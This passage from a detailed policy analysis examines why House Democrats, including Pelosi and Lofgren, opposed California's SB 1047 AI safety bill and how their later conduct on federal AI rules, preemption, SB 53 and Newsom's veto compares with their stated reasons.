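Pelosi's husband, Paul, owned between $16 million and $80 million in stocks and options in Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, according to her 2023 financial disclosure, which Lovely cited in The Guardian. The range is wide because members report asset values in bands. Google and Microsoft had large AI businesses, Amazon had invested in Anthropic, and Nvidia sold the chips most developers used to train their models. When Lovely asked about a conflict of interest, a spokesperson said that Pelosi herself "does not own any stocks" and was not involved in any transactions.

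The reply addressed trading, but not whether her household could gain or lose from legislation. The household did have a financial interest in the industry's success, but that does not show how much it stood to lose from this bill. SB 1047 would have imposed testing, audits and possible penalties on four of the world's most valuable companies or their partners and customers. If it had reduced the value of the holdings by 0.1 percent, the family would have lost between $16,000 and $80,000. Investors had little reason to expect a larger fall, because the penalty for a first violation could not have exceeded 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model.

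Timing also weakens the investment explanation, because the Pelosis' interest in large technology companies predated SB 1047 and would have given Nancy Pelosi a reason to oppose many earlier attempts to regulate the industry. Some critics think her record fits that pattern. NOTUS reported that advocates of regulation faulted her for slow progress on antitrust bills and for failing to pass rules on social media when Democrats held power. J.B. Branch of the consumer group Public Citizen told the outlet that she had balanced Democrats suspicious of big technology companies against donors from the sector. That history suggests a general caution about regulating technology, which could come from investments, donors, her city's economy or her view of good policy.

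Reporters found in 2021 that Lofgren's daughter was a lawyer for Google, Lovely wrote in The Guardian. A watchdog group then asked Pelosi to negotiate Lofgren's recusal from her roles in antitrust oversight, and Eshoo and Khanna defended Lofgren. Google opposed SB 1047, but Lovely did not connect the daughter's work with the bill.

Lofgren's *Financial Disclosure Report* (Clerk of the House, 2026) lists a state pension, a bank account and her husband's stake in the software company Deskworks, worth between $100,001 and $250,000. It covers 2025, so it doesn't show what she owned when she wrote to Wiener. It offers no clear evidence that her investments motivated her opposition.

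### Pelosi, Wiener and her House seat

In 2018, Pelosi publicly supported an earlier Wiener bill to regulate technology. SB 822, which became law, was written to restore net neutrality in California by requiring internet providers to treat all online traffic alike. A Republican majority at the Federal Communications Commission had repealed the national rules in December 2017. Broadband Breakfast's *California State Senator Eyes Pelosi's House Seat* (2025) noted that the bill was still a prominent part of Wiener's record when he ran for Congress.

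Her support for SB 822 shows that she had no general objection to state technology laws or to Wiener's bills. But the comparison doesn't establish her motive in 2024. In 2018, Democrats wanted California to restore a protection that a Republican administration had removed. In 2024, a Democratic administration was already working on AI, and Congress had never passed AI rules for California to restore. SB 822's leading opponents were internet providers such as AT&T and Comcast, while SB 1047's were AI developers and their investors. Her change of position is consistent with a new rivalry, but also with the interests of her party and of companies in her city.

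Wiener was widely known to want Nancy Pelosi's House seat. *In race for Pelosi's seat, her famed political influence was a factor* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reported that he had long wanted to succeed her but had held off out of deference. Her daughter Christine, a lawyer and Democratic Party activist, was the other likely candidate. According to a Hoover Institution commentary, people had assumed before 2025 that Christine would succeed her mother.

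According to KQED, Politico first reported the theory that Pelosi opposed SB 1047 because Wiener might run against her daughter. Pelosi rejected the theory on the radio on 29 August 2024, saying of Politico, "They don't know what they're talking about." She said elections had nothing to do with her opposition and that she did not want California "going down a bad path on something this serious."

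The theory continued to circulate after Pelosi denied it. In October, Politico attributed it to "some Wiener backers", who saw her opposition as a proxy fight for the coming contest with Christine. Christine declined to say whether she was considering a run. *Gavin Newsom and Silicon Valley quash AI safety effort* (2024), an account of the veto, went further and described Pelosi's intervention as "widely seen as an effort to undercut Wiener". Both sources report what other people believed about her. Wiener's supporters had a reason to prefer a personal explanation, since it let them discount her criticism of the bill.

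The order of events in August also weakens the rivalry theory. Lofgren objected first, and eight members had asked for a veto before Pelosi issued her statement. None of those eight was competing with Wiener for a House seat in San Francisco. Pelosi could have opposed the bill simply because she trusted Lofgren. Rivalry would better explain why she issued her own statement after her colleagues had made the case, but she also had other reasons to do so as a former Speaker whose city was at the center of the industry.

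### How the contest turned out

Wiener entered the race on 22 October 2025, before Pelosi had announced her plans. Axios' *Scott Wiener launches bid for Pelosi's seat* (2025) noted that he had previously indicated he would wait for her to retire. "I have enormous respect for Speaker Emerita Pelosi," he said the same day in CBS News' *San Francisco state Sen. Scott Wiener announces 2026 run*.

Pelosi announced her retirement on 6 November, two weeks after Wiener launched his campaign, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pelosi's Retirement Throws Open Race for San Francisco Seat* (2025). Four days later, Christine chose to run for Wiener's state Senate seat instead, SFist's *Christine Pelosi Will Not Run For Congress, Will Run For State Senate* (2025) reported. That seat would become vacant in January 2027 only if he won the House seat. Her decision meant that the contest between her and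 Wiener that people had predicted in 2024 never took place.

In May 2026, Pelosi endorsed Connie Chan, a member of San Francisco's Board of Supervisors. She explained her choice by telling NBC News that "we have to have women at the table", according to the Los Angeles Times. The endorsement helped Chan reach the general election. Wiener still led the June primary, with 43 percent to Chan's 30 percent, according to the columnist Nevius in *Nancy Pelosi stoops to conquer*.

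Pelosi then campaigned hard against Wiener. Nevius wrote that she criticized him on X and assigned her communications director to Chan's campaign, and he quoted a Politico report that she had hosted several six-figure fundraisers. AI became an issue between them again when Wiener's campaign released a chatbot that parodied Chan by answering no to every question. Pelosi called it "a gross misuse of AI", and Wiener removed it and apologized.

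Chan conceded on 4 November 2026. Wiener led her 55 percent to 44 percent with about 57 percent of ballots counted, according to KTVU's *Scott Wiener defeats Connie Chan in California's District 11 race*. The Los Angeles Times' *State Sen. Scott Wiener to succeed Pelosi in San Francisco House seat* (2026) called the result a rare defeat for Pelosi in her home city. Pelosi congratulated Wiener and offered her office's help with the transition.

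### What hindsight can add

The 2026 campaign makes a personal motive in 2024 more believable, because it shows that Pelosi was willing to work publicly against Wiener. It also confirms that he was serious about succeeding her. Wiener told an interviewer that their relationship had become "a little bit strained" as he made clear that he would run in 2026 and would not step aside for Pelosi's daughter Christine, according to KION.

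But most accounts attribute the break to something that happened after SB 1047. CBS News' *Wiener claims victory in race for Pelosi's congressional seat after Chan concedes* called Wiener Pelosi's "longtime political ally" and said people widely saw her endorsement of Chan as a rebuke for entering the race before she had announced her retirement. Wiener entered in October 2025, fourteen months after her statement on the bill. Nevius gave the same explanation first and her hopes for Christine second. If Pelosi's anger began when Wiener entered the race, it could explain her whole campaign against him, but it would not show why she opposed the bill in August 2024.

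Christine's choice of race further complicates the family motive. Once she was running for Wiener's state Senate seat, she needed him to win the House seat and vacate his own. SFist suggested at the time that Pelosi might endorse Wiener to help her daughter. Pelosi instead spent months trying to defeat him, so at least by 2026 her opposition to Wiener did not depend on Christine's immediate interests.

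Pelosi's dispute with Wiener could have played some part in 2024, alongside a sincere belief that the bill was bad for California. Better evidence would have to come from that August, such as messages between Pelosi and her advisers about the statement or testimony from someone who helped her decide to issue it. Without such evidence, the rivalry remains a plausible additional motive for one of the nine members. Lofgren's objections would have reached Newsom even if the rivalry had not existed.

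## Whether later conduct fits the case for federal rules

In October 2024, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) asked Pelosi and the members who had sought the veto to pursue whistleblower protections in Congress like those in SB 1047. Its president, Brad Carson, reminded them that they had supported these provisions of the bill. In extracts that MacKenzie published, Carson argued that the protections were urgent because nondisclosure agreements kept AI companies' staff from telling federal officials about risks. He included Pelosi even though she had not signed the joint letter.

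The members' later conduct is a fair test of their argument for federal rules, but the test applies to some of them more than others. Only Lofgren and Eshoo had argued at length, in the Rivas letter, that California should defer to Congress. Pelosi had pointed to federal work already under way, and the other six had signed a veto request that apparently did not emphasize that argument. Eshoo and Cárdenas left the House in January 2025, so only seven of the nine have a longer record.

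### The federal bills

Congress still had not passed whistleblower protections for AI workers in December 2025, when a coalition letter published by Transparency International U.S. (2025) urged it to pass the bipartisan AI Whistleblower Protection Act. The bill's best-known sponsor was Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican. It is unclear whether any of the seven cosponsored it, but none appears to have led the effort as Carson had asked.

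Lofgren worked mainly on bills in her own committee. On 25 June 2026, the Science Committee approved ten AI bills, which she described in Office of Rep. Zoe Lofgren's *Ranking Member Lofgren's Opening Statement at Full Committee Markup* (2026). She had introduced one of them, the Workforce for AI Trust Act, and co-sponsored another on federal data. Three of the others concerned testing or transparency:

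- The AI Security and Innovation Act would give a permanent legal basis to the federal center that measures the risks of advanced AI.
- The AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act would have NIST build a database of AI flaws that threaten safety or security.
- The READ AI Models Act would have NIST write guidance on how developers document their models.

Eshoo had first introduced a fourth, the CREATE AI Act, in the previous Congress. It would give researchers shared computing power and data, which makes it the nearest federal equivalent of CalCompute. Of the parts of SB 1047 that the members had praised, they pursued this one most clearly in Congress.

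As Lofgren described them, the ten bills direct federal agencies to measure, teach, fund research and write guidance. None would require a developer to test a model for critical harm or publish a safety plan. This fits her 2024 argument that the science of testing had to mature before the law relied on it, but the bills do less than readers might have expected from her statement on the day of the veto.

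Lofgren had limited power to do more, because Republicans controlled the House throughout and binding safety rules for AI developers fall largely to the Energy and Commerce Committee, not hers. In *Ranking Member Lofgren Applauds Passage of Ten AI Bills* (Office of Rep. Zoe Lofgren, 2026), she complained that Republicans had blocked several Democratic priorities. Her examples were data centers, community colleges and young people's exposure to AI. She did not mention any failed attempt to regulate the most powerful models.

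### Deference and preemption

A member could oppose SB 1047 in 2024 and a ban on state AI laws in 2025 without contradiction, because asking a state to defer is different from supporting preemption. Lofgren and Eshoo asked California's legislators not to pass one bill. The legislators were free to pass it anyway, and did, but preemption would have removed that choice.

The ban first appeared in H.R. 1, a large budget bill that the House passed on 22 May 2025. According to The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *The Leadership Conference Letter With 50+ Signatures to U.S. Senate*, it would have stopped states for ten years from enforcing laws that restricted or regulated AI. All seven members voted against H.R. 1, as did every other Democrat who voted. But the bill also cut taxes and Medicaid spending, and Democrats would have opposed it even without the AI clause. In a letter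 to Senate leaders published by the Office of Rep. Doris Matsui (2025), a group of California Democrats wrote that their concerns about H.R. 1 went "far beyond this provision".

Senators voted on the clause separately and removed it, 99 to 1. House members had no separate vote on it, so their letters and remarks are better evidence of what they thought.

Doris Matsui, a Sacramento Democrat, organized several letters. Her announcement of the California Democrats' letter, Office of Rep. Doris Matsui's *Matsui Leads CA Colleagues in Opposing AI Moratorium in Reconciliation Bill* (2025), reproduces the text without the signatures, so it does not show which of the seven joined her. A week later, according to Office of Rep. Doris Matsui's *Matsui, McClain Delaney, Landsman, Carter Urge Senate Leadership to Strike Provision* (2025), she and three colleagues led another letter, which opposed making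 federal broadband money conditional on the moratorium. None of the nine was among its four leaders.

The clearest evidence is a letter of 26 November, in which Matsui and 80 others objected to a new attempt to block state AI laws. House Republican leaders were considering making that attempt through the annual defense bill, according to Alvarez (2025) in *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*. The Office of Rep. Doris Matsui (2025) published the letter with every signature. Khanna, Pelosi and Bera signed it, but Lofgren, Peters, Barragán and Correa did not.

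The signers also opposed an executive order that President Trump was reportedly preparing, which would challenge state AI laws in court and withhold federal money from states that kept them. Trump issued the order on 11 December. Lofgren, who had not signed the letter, called the order "not lawful" the same day in House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Slams Trump White House for Illegal Plan* (2025), so a missing signature is weak evidence of support for preemption. She still wanted a federal standard, and told Trump to work with Congress if he was worried about contradictory state laws.

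Lofgren had drawn the same distinction at a September hearing, according to the transcript of the House Judiciary Committee's *AI at a Crossroads* (2025). She reminded the committee that she had criticized Wiener's bill, which she thought "overreached in the national security effort". But she called it "problematic" to preempt state laws while Congress had nothing in place, and said some matters properly belonged to the states.

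Other exchanges at the hearing brought out the strongest argument on each side. Lieu asked how a company with a single model could cope if one state required tests in 27 areas and another in 35. Neil Richards, a law professor who opposed broad preemption, conceded that this would be "very challenging". But when Jamie Raskin, the committee's senior Democrat, asked whether Congress had ever removed state laws while it decided what to do, Richards could not think of a precedent.

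Democrats who opposed the moratorium argued that states must be free to act because Congress had passed no meaningful protections. Congress had also passed none by August 2024, when Lofgren and Eshoo asked California to wait. Asking California to wait is compatible with opposing a moratorium, but this argument against the moratorium weakens the case for their request.

By 2025, Lofgren had some reason to trust the federal government less. She said at the hearing that the House had not revived its AI task force and that the Trump administration had "eviscerated" NIST, the agency her federal approach relied on. These changes affected what the federal government could do, but they also followed a change of party in the White House, so it is hard to separate her judgement of federal capacity from partisanship.

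### What they said about SB 53

SB 53, Wiener's next attempt, became law on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto of SB 1047. It protects whistleblowers and requires the largest developers to disclose how they manage severe risks, but has no shutdown requirement.

Khanna, Pelosi and Bera endorsed the law by signing Matsui's November letter. The signers called it a "common-sense framework" that protected the public without slowing innovation or overburdening smaller developers. They also liked that it could be aligned with federal standards if Congress adopted any. The endorsement came eight weeks after Newsom signed the bill, so it does not show that the three supported the bill while it was pending.

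It also carried little risk of offending the industry. The signers noted that Anthropic had endorsed SB 53, while OpenAI and Meta, which had opposed SB 1047, had welcomed the new law. The three members may have preferred a lighter law on its merits or found it easier to support one that large companies had accepted.

Correa raised SB 53 at the September hearing, while the bill awaited Newsom's decision. He asked Kevin Frazier, a fellow at the University of Texas School of Law, whether he agreed with anything in it. Frazier called it the "least bad option" among state proposals on AI development and praised its whistleblower protections. Correa did not give his own opinion. Lofgren spoke later in the hearing without mentioning the bill, and neither Peters nor Barragán appears to have taken a public position on it.

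None of the nine appears to have asked Newsom to veto SB 53. Lofgren and Eshoo had argued that regulating frontier AI was a job for Congress, an objection that applied equally to SB 53 and SB 1047. The lack of a second campaign suggests that most of the nine cared more about the content of SB 1047 than about which government was acting. Their silence is only modest evidence, since members of Congress rarely comment on state bills.

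### The 2026 draft and the missing federal law

On 4 June 2026, Jay Obernolte, the House task force's former Republican co-chair, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. Peters was one of four other members who joined the release, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). No one else from the nine joined.

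Hendrix's *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) explained that the draft would impose binding duties on companies that have trained a frontier model and earn at least $500 million a year. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported that the largest developers would undergo an audit every six months, while SB 1047 had required only one a year. The draft also included whistleblower protections, according to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*. Peters thus backed federal versions of several ideas from the bill he had asked Newsom to veto.

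In exchange, states would lose the power to regulate the development of AI models for three years. They could still regulate how people used AI and keep their general laws on matters such as privacy and civil rights. This preemption was much narrower than the ten-year moratorium, which had offered no federal safety rules in return. Trahan had signed Matsui's November letter, so a member could oppose that kind of ban without opposing all preemption.

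Many Democrats and their allies still rejected the exchange. Hendrix reported that Lieu and the other co-chairs of a House Democratic commission on AI said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue". Carson, who had asked the members for federal whistleblower protections in 2024, opposed the draft because of its preemption clause. The coalition behind the December letter had already said that Congress must never trade whistleblower protections for preemption.

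State legislators also objected, in a letter that Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) published. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who had mocked the House Democrats' inaction in 2024, was the only Californian to sign. The legislators claimed that the draft would override state laws without a federal framework to replace them. That was inaccurate for frontier safety, where the draft set binding rules, but it may have been fairer for some of the other laws affected.

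The sponsors then split the draft into separate bills. The main safety provisions became the FRONTIER Act, introduced on 23 July. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) described the bill as proposing audits and transparency reports for frontier developers. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that it would also require companies to write plans for severe risks and report safety incidents.

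As of 17 September 2026, the FRONTIER Act had not yet had a hearing in Energy and Commerce, and none of the related bills approved by the Science Committee had reached the House floor. Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and thought a combined bill could get a floor vote in December. Two years after the veto, the United States still had no binding federal safety law for the most powerful models.

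Sam Liccardo, who now holds Eshoo's former seat, told Saxena that he had not yet seen a serious AI bill reach the floor. His priority was catastrophic risk, including cyberattacks and AI systems that pursue goals their operators did not intend. Eshoo and Lofgren had criticized SB 1047 for focusing on such risks.

### Consistency, member by member

| Member | Conduct after the veto | Fit with the case for federal rules |
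|---|---|---|
| Peters | Backed the 2026 draft, including its preemption clause | Strong |
| Lofgren | Backed research and standards bills; opposed preemption without a federal standard and the executive order | Consistent in principle, but without binding rules |
| Eshoo | Left Congress in January 2025; colleagues carried on her CREATE AI Act | Some support, but little time to test it |
| Pelosi | Opposed the moratorium and executive order; endorsed SB 53 | Poor, though it fits her view that California had its own responsibility |
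| Khanna | Same as Pelosi | Weak, but his own 2024 statement had not relied on federal rules |
| Bera | Same as Pelosi | Weak, but he had made no separate argument for federal rules |
| Correa | Complained of federal inaction; asked about SB 53 | Unclear |
| Barragán | Voted against H.R. 1; no clear position on later proposals | Unknown |
| Cárdenas | Left Congress in January 2025 | Unknown |

Of the nine, only Peters clearly backed both setting binding federal rules and overriding state ones. He may have wanted such federal rules all along, or AI's progress since 2024 may have changed his mind about how strict they should be. Either way, he accepted some federal duties much like the state duties he had opposed.

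Lofgren's record does not suggest that she used the federal argument only to stop SB 1047. She had worked on federal AI policy before the bill and continued afterwards, and she repeated her criticism of the bill a year after the veto, when she had nothing obvious to gain. Her later opposition to preemption also matches the Rivas letter, in which she and Eshoo had defended other California laws against preemption. The weakness in her position is that she wanted California to wait for federal rules, but the bills she promoted would not have supplied them.

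Correa came close to admitting this problem at the September hearing. He thought the choice between state and federal control mattered less than Congress's failure to act, and complained that "we just can't move on this stuff". He did not say whether this had changed his view of SB 1047.

Pelosi's statements are the hardest to reconcile. In August 2024, she cited the work of Congress and the Biden administration as context for opposing SB 1047. In November 2025, she signed a letter claiming that the federal government had yet to "even seriously discuss" a comprehensive AI safety law. The earlier work may not have counted as "comprehensive", but if so, it was a poor reason for California not to pass its own law.

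Her support for SB 53 fits better with what she told KQED after SB 1047 passed, that California should act but needed a better bill. It also complicates the theory that she opposed SB 1047 out of rivalry with Wiener, since he had been running for her seat for five weeks when she signed the letter praising his new law.

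## What the votes and Newsom's own words show

Lofgren and Eshoo tried to stop the bill in the Legislature before it reached Newsom. Wiener kept pursuing it, Speaker Rivas voted for it, and both houses passed it comfortably.

### The Legislature's votes

The California Legislature's record gives these tallies for the Senate's first vote and everything after it:

| Date | Vote | Ayes | Noes |
|---|---|---|---|
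| 21 May | Senate | 32 | 1 |
| 18 June | Assembly privacy committee | 8 | 0 |
| 2 July | Assembly judiciary committee | 9 | 1 |
| 15 August | Assembly Appropriations Committee | 11 | 3 |
| 28 August | Assembly | 48 | 16 |
| 29 August | Senate, on the Assembly's changes | 30 | 9 |

Some reported vote counts differ from the official ones. Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* gave the Assembly vote as 41–9, which would mean the bill passed with the minimum number of votes, a majority of the 80 seats. Assembly members can add their votes after the first count if the outcome stays the same, so 41–9 was probably an early tally. If so, seven more members then joined each side. *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, reported the final Senate vote as 29–9, one aye short of the official count.

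The California State Assembly's *Assembly Daily Journal* (2024) lists the votes by name but not by party. Sorting the names by party gives this breakdown of the Assembly vote:

| Party | Aye | No | Present but not voting | Absent through illness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 46 | 7 | 7 | 2 |
| Republicans | 2 | 9 | 6 | 0 |

Of the 60 Democrats present that day, 14, almost a quarter, withheld their support. Seven voted no: Jasmeet Bains, Jacqui Irwin, Evan Low, Kevin McCarty, Cottie Petrie-Norris, Luz Rivas and Avelino Valencia. The other seven did not vote, probably on purpose, since the journal records all of them voting on the bills immediately before and after SB 1047. A bill needs 41 ayes however many members vote, so not voting hurts it as much as voting no.

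It is harder to say how many of the 14 had changed their minds. The full Assembly had not voted on the bill before the letters, and only a minority of its members sat on the committees that had, so a Democrat who voted no on 28 August may have disliked the bill since February.

The Senate offers a better comparison because it voted both before and after the letters, and support there hardly changed. The bill lost two ayes between May and August. The noes rose from one to nine, mostly because senators who had not voted in May voted in August. LegiScan's *Votes* shows that seven senators did not vote in May. Those seven and the single no add up to eight, the number of Republicans in the Senate at the time. The totals can't prove that these were the same people, but the committee vote suggests they were. Open States' *Vote on SB 1047* shows that all five Democrats on the Senate Appropriations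 Committee voted for the bill on 16 May, while its two Republicans did not vote.

By late August the Senate had 31 Democrats and nine Republicans, because Marie Alvarado-Gil, whom Open States lists as a Republican, had changed parties that month. The bill received 30 ayes, so at least one Democrat did not vote for it. Wiener's office called the vote bipartisan, and if that means a Republican voted yes, at least two Democrats did not. These minimums for Democratic dissent don't show how many senators changed their votes.

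Some of the Assembly votes suggest a connection with the members of Congress. Low was running for the House seat that Eshoo was giving up, and Luz Rivas was running for the one Cárdenas was leaving. Candidates have reasons to listen to the person they hope to succeed. But Low's Assembly district was in Silicon Valley, so he likely knew without hearing from Eshoo that local companies disliked the bill.

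The letters don't seem to have influenced state legislators much, even those who shared voters with the letter writers. Matt Haney and Phil Ting, who represented San Francisco in the Assembly, voted for the bill less than two weeks after Pelosi's statement. So did Marc Berman of Palo Alto, Ash Kalra of San Jose and Alex Lee, whose district included Fremont.

The letters' effect on votes is also hard to separate from other influences. On the day of the joint letter, Wiener softened the bill, which should have won him votes. Google, Meta, OpenAI, investors and the business chambers were all working against it at the time. A legislator who turned against the bill that month could have been responding to the letters or to any of these opponents. The joint letter, which had the most signatures, was not addressed to legislators.

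The size of the Assembly vote did matter for Newsom, because it let him veto the bill without much fear that legislators would reverse him. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house, or 27 senators and 54 Assembly members. The bill had passed with 30 votes in the Senate but only 48 in the Assembly, and the Legislature had not overridden any governor for more than forty years.

### What Newsom said before the veto

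Before any of the nine wrote, Newsom already believed that California should act on AI and that it could easily over-regulate it. In September 2023 he issued an executive order that, among other things, had state agencies analyze how AI could threaten California's critical infrastructure. In May 2024, at a summit on generative AI in San Francisco, he warned that the state could put itself in a perilous position if it over-regulated the technology. Lofgren's first letter followed on 7 August.

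This baseline rules out the simplest explanation, that the members persuaded a governor who had been comfortable with the bill, but it doesn't show that he had already decided to veto it. A governor with a general worry about over-regulation can still sign many AI bills, and by his own account Newsom signed more than a dozen in the 30 days before he vetoed this one.

Newsom gave his first clear public signal on SB 1047 in mid-September, when the bill was on his desk. At Dreamforce, Salesforce's annual conference, he said that California had to be at the forefront of regulating AI but that this bill was the wrong way to do it. According to TheWrap's *Newsom Vetoes Artificial Intelligence 'Safety' Bill*, he thought it would "have a chilling effect on the industry". He singled out the open-source community as especially exposed.

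That was Lofgren's longest argument, and nothing else Newsom said in public comes as close to her first letter. Li, Engine and Andreessen Horowitz often made the same complaint. Newsom had voiced the worry in general terms in May and now applied it to a particular bill. The obvious reason is that the Legislature had sent him the bill and he had to decide on it.

### The veto message beside the letters

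A California governor who vetoes a bill returns it with a message giving the reasons. *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024) is a little over two pages long and names none of the nine members. The table compares Newsom's main points with the members' closest arguments.

| Newsom's point | Nearest argument from the members | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| California leads in AI and has 32 of the 50 leading companies | The bill puts the state's economy at risk | Same concern, without their prediction that companies would leave |
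| The state is already acting on misinformation, deepfakes, privacy, infrastructure and jobs | The bill neglects present harms | Similar list, put to a different use |
| Small, cheap models may be as dangerous as large ones | Small firms should not be left out | Loose |
| Rules should depend on where and how people use a system | None | None |
| AI is "still in its infancy" | AI safety methods are in their "infancy" | Same word, different subject |
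| Regulation must rest on empirical evidence | There is little scientific evidence of severe risk, and testing is immature | Close |
| The state cannot wait for a catastrophe before it acts | The severe risks are hypothetical | Opposed |
| California may have to act alone if Congress does not | California should defer to Congress | Opposed |

The real overlap between Newsom and Lofgren is their demand for evidence. Newsom would not settle for "a solution that is not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems, and he wanted any California approach to rest on "empirical evidence and science". Lofgren had told Wiener much the same in August. But Lofgren wanted the Legislature to put the bill aside and study the subject, while Newsom wrote that safety protocols "must be adopted" and that bad actors should face severe and enforceable consequences. He explicitly agreed with Wiener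 on this.

Lofgren's statement on the day of the veto sounds more like Newsom than her letters do, because it also called for a framework based on empirical data. But she was responding to his decision, so if either borrowed the word "empirical", it may well have been Lofgren.

As an example of evidence-based work, Newsom cited the guidance on national security risks that the US AI Safety Institute was developing at NIST. Lofgren had also emphasized NIST's unfinished guidance. Neither addressed the clauses that tied SB 1047 to that work.

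Newsom's main objection was to the bill's choice of what to regulate. He thought that covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models might turn out to be "equally or even more dangerous". He also complained that the bill ignored whether a system operated in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) reported both points.

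The members had raised neither of Newsom's objections. They came closest in the Rivas letter, where Lofgren and Eshoo objected to exempting small firms, but they were concerned about the power of big companies, not the danger of small models. Otherwise, the members had mostly worried that the bill would hurt small firms, so a law that met Newsom's objection by covering small models would have been worse in their view. Newsom's position on regulating uses was closer to that of Engine, the startup group.

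Newsom was partly right about the bill. The state could have reset the computing thresholds, but the $100 million cost minimum would have changed only with inflation. The bill therefore would not have covered a dangerous model that cost less, unless it was made by fine-tuning a covered model.

Newsom's claim that the bill applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" was less fair. Developers would have had to meet their duties whether people used a model to write poetry or to run a power station, but those duties concerned only critical harm. Newsom also described the new Board of Frontier Models as overseeing the models' development, when its main power would have been to approve regulations.

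Some people doubted that Newsom believed his main objection. In the blog post *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, thezvi, who supported the bill, accepted that Newsom might have made a political calculation but not that he found the bill insufficiently comprehensive. Newsom gave that doubt some support a year later when he signed SB 53, which also concentrates on the largest developers and so leaves the same gap in the coverage of small models that he had blamed for a false sense of security. He may have cared less about the gap because SB 53 imposed lighter duties, or he may have changed his mind, but it is hard to see how the gap could have decided the veto.

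Lofgren and Eshoo had asked California to defer to Congress, but Newsom wrote that he disagreed with anyone who said the state had no role in regulating the "potential national security implications" of AI. A "California-only approach may well be warranted", he continued, "especially absent federal action by Congress".

Newsom did not say whom he was answering. He may well have been answering Lofgren and Eshoo, who had sent him a copy of the Rivas letter, but businesses had been arguing for national rules since the spring, and his answer fits both groups' arguments. In a committee analysis that CalMatters' *SB 1047* reproduces, a coalition of industry associations wanted California to follow federal guidance on issues that "transcend national borders". Lofgren and Eshoo later made a similar point about a technology that crossed borders.

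Newsom's list of "current, rapidly evolving risks" included misinformation, deepfakes and disruption to jobs, which Lofgren had also cited. She had used such harms to show what SB 1047 left out, but Newsom used them to show that California was already passing other bills, a point Wiener had made to Lofgren on 11 August. Newsom's list also included threats to critical infrastructure, one of the dangers that SB 1047 addressed and that the members had called hypothetical.

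Much of the members' case does not appear in Newsom's veto message. He did not mention open-weight models, the shutdown requirement, liability for other people's misuse, startups, China, companies leaving the state, or controls on the physical materials for weapons. He also did not mention CalCompute or the whistleblower protections, the parts of the bill the members liked.

### What the wording can prove

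Newsom's veto message does not mention open-weight models, though he had raised the open-source community in front of an audience less than two weeks earlier. An argument could therefore have mattered to him without appearing in the message.

A veto message is a public justification that staff usually help draft. The governor wants it to withstand reporters' questions, satisfy allies and leave him room to sign a similar bill later. It shows which reasons he was willing to defend publicly, which may not be his actual reasons for the veto.

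Shared phrases are also weak evidence that the members influenced Newsom's message. He called the bill "well-intentioned", as Pelosi had six weeks before, but the CCIA had used the same phrase, Li had written "well-meaning", and politicians often say this about bills they oppose. The word "infancy" appears in both his message and the joint letter, but it is common in writing about new technology, and Newsom applied it to AI in general while the letter applied it to methods for making AI safe. His message shares no long passage or unusual error with the members' statements.

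The disagreements are more informative, because Newsom did not have to mention Congress. He vetoed the bill, as two senior Democrats had hoped, but chose to reject a position they had put to him in writing. Their plea for deference apparently did not persuade him, though almost any governor of California would defend the state's power to legislate, whatever he thought in private.

One practical link to Pelosi appears in Newsom's emailed statement announcing the veto, which was separate from his veto message. Axios reported that he said in the statement he was working with Fei-Fei Li and other researchers and industry leaders. Pelosi had referred readers to Li in August. Newsom may have followed Pelosi's lead, but Li was so well known that he didn't need Pelosi to find her.

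Newsom's veto message is least useful for judging whether the nine House Democrats helped him through their standing rather than their arguments. A governor who already disliked the bill, and who found it easier to veto once a former Speaker and eight colleagues had opposed it, could have written the same message, because he would have had no reason to mention them.

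## What participants and reporters say moved Newsom

Only Newsom knows directly why he vetoed the bill. In September 2024, he presented himself as undecided. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills*, he recalled standing backstage at an AI conference while two leaders in the field argued over whether he should sign it. Days before the veto, he said that with a bill like this "it depends on who the last person on the call was".

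If Newsom meant that literally, one well-timed call from Pelosi could have decided the matter, though he did not say who had called him. He was probably less open to persuasion than he sounded, because he had already warned in public that the bill could chill the industry. A governor also has reasons to sound undecided while people are lobbying him, since it keeps both sides hopeful and willing to talk.

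### Accounts of the decision

Politico's *Gavin Newsom and Silicon Valley quash AI safety effort* gives the fullest account. Its reporters called the opposition from Congress "another blow" to Wiener, starting with Lofgren and culminating with Pelosi, "who is close to Newsom". But they gave more space to technology companies and investors, and wrote that the bill's opponents had found "a willing partner" in the governor. In this account, the members of Congress strengthened a case that Newsom already wanted to accept.

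Politico and the Los Angeles Times also quoted people who worked for Newsom or had taken part in the fight.

| Speaker | Position | Basis | What they thought moved Newsom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob Salladay | Newsom's spokesman | Works for him | A wish to protect the public and foster innovation at once |
| Dee Dee Myers | Head of Newsom's business development office | Works for him | A general preference for "smart regulations" that balance interests |
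| Jim Wunderman | Leader of the Bay Area Council, a business group that includes large technology companies | Inference | A belief that the bill would slow AI in California |
| Kim-Mai Cutler | Investor active in San Francisco politics | Inference | Organized local opposition, and the state's reliance on income tax from the industry |
| Nathan Calvin | Policy counsel at a co-sponsor | Inference | The energy of an industry unused to substantive regulation |
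| Teri Olle | Director of another co-sponsor, Economic Security California Action | Inference | The money and influence of the industry |
| Catie Stewart | Political consultant who used to work for Wiener | Inference | Fear of angering donors before a possible run for president |

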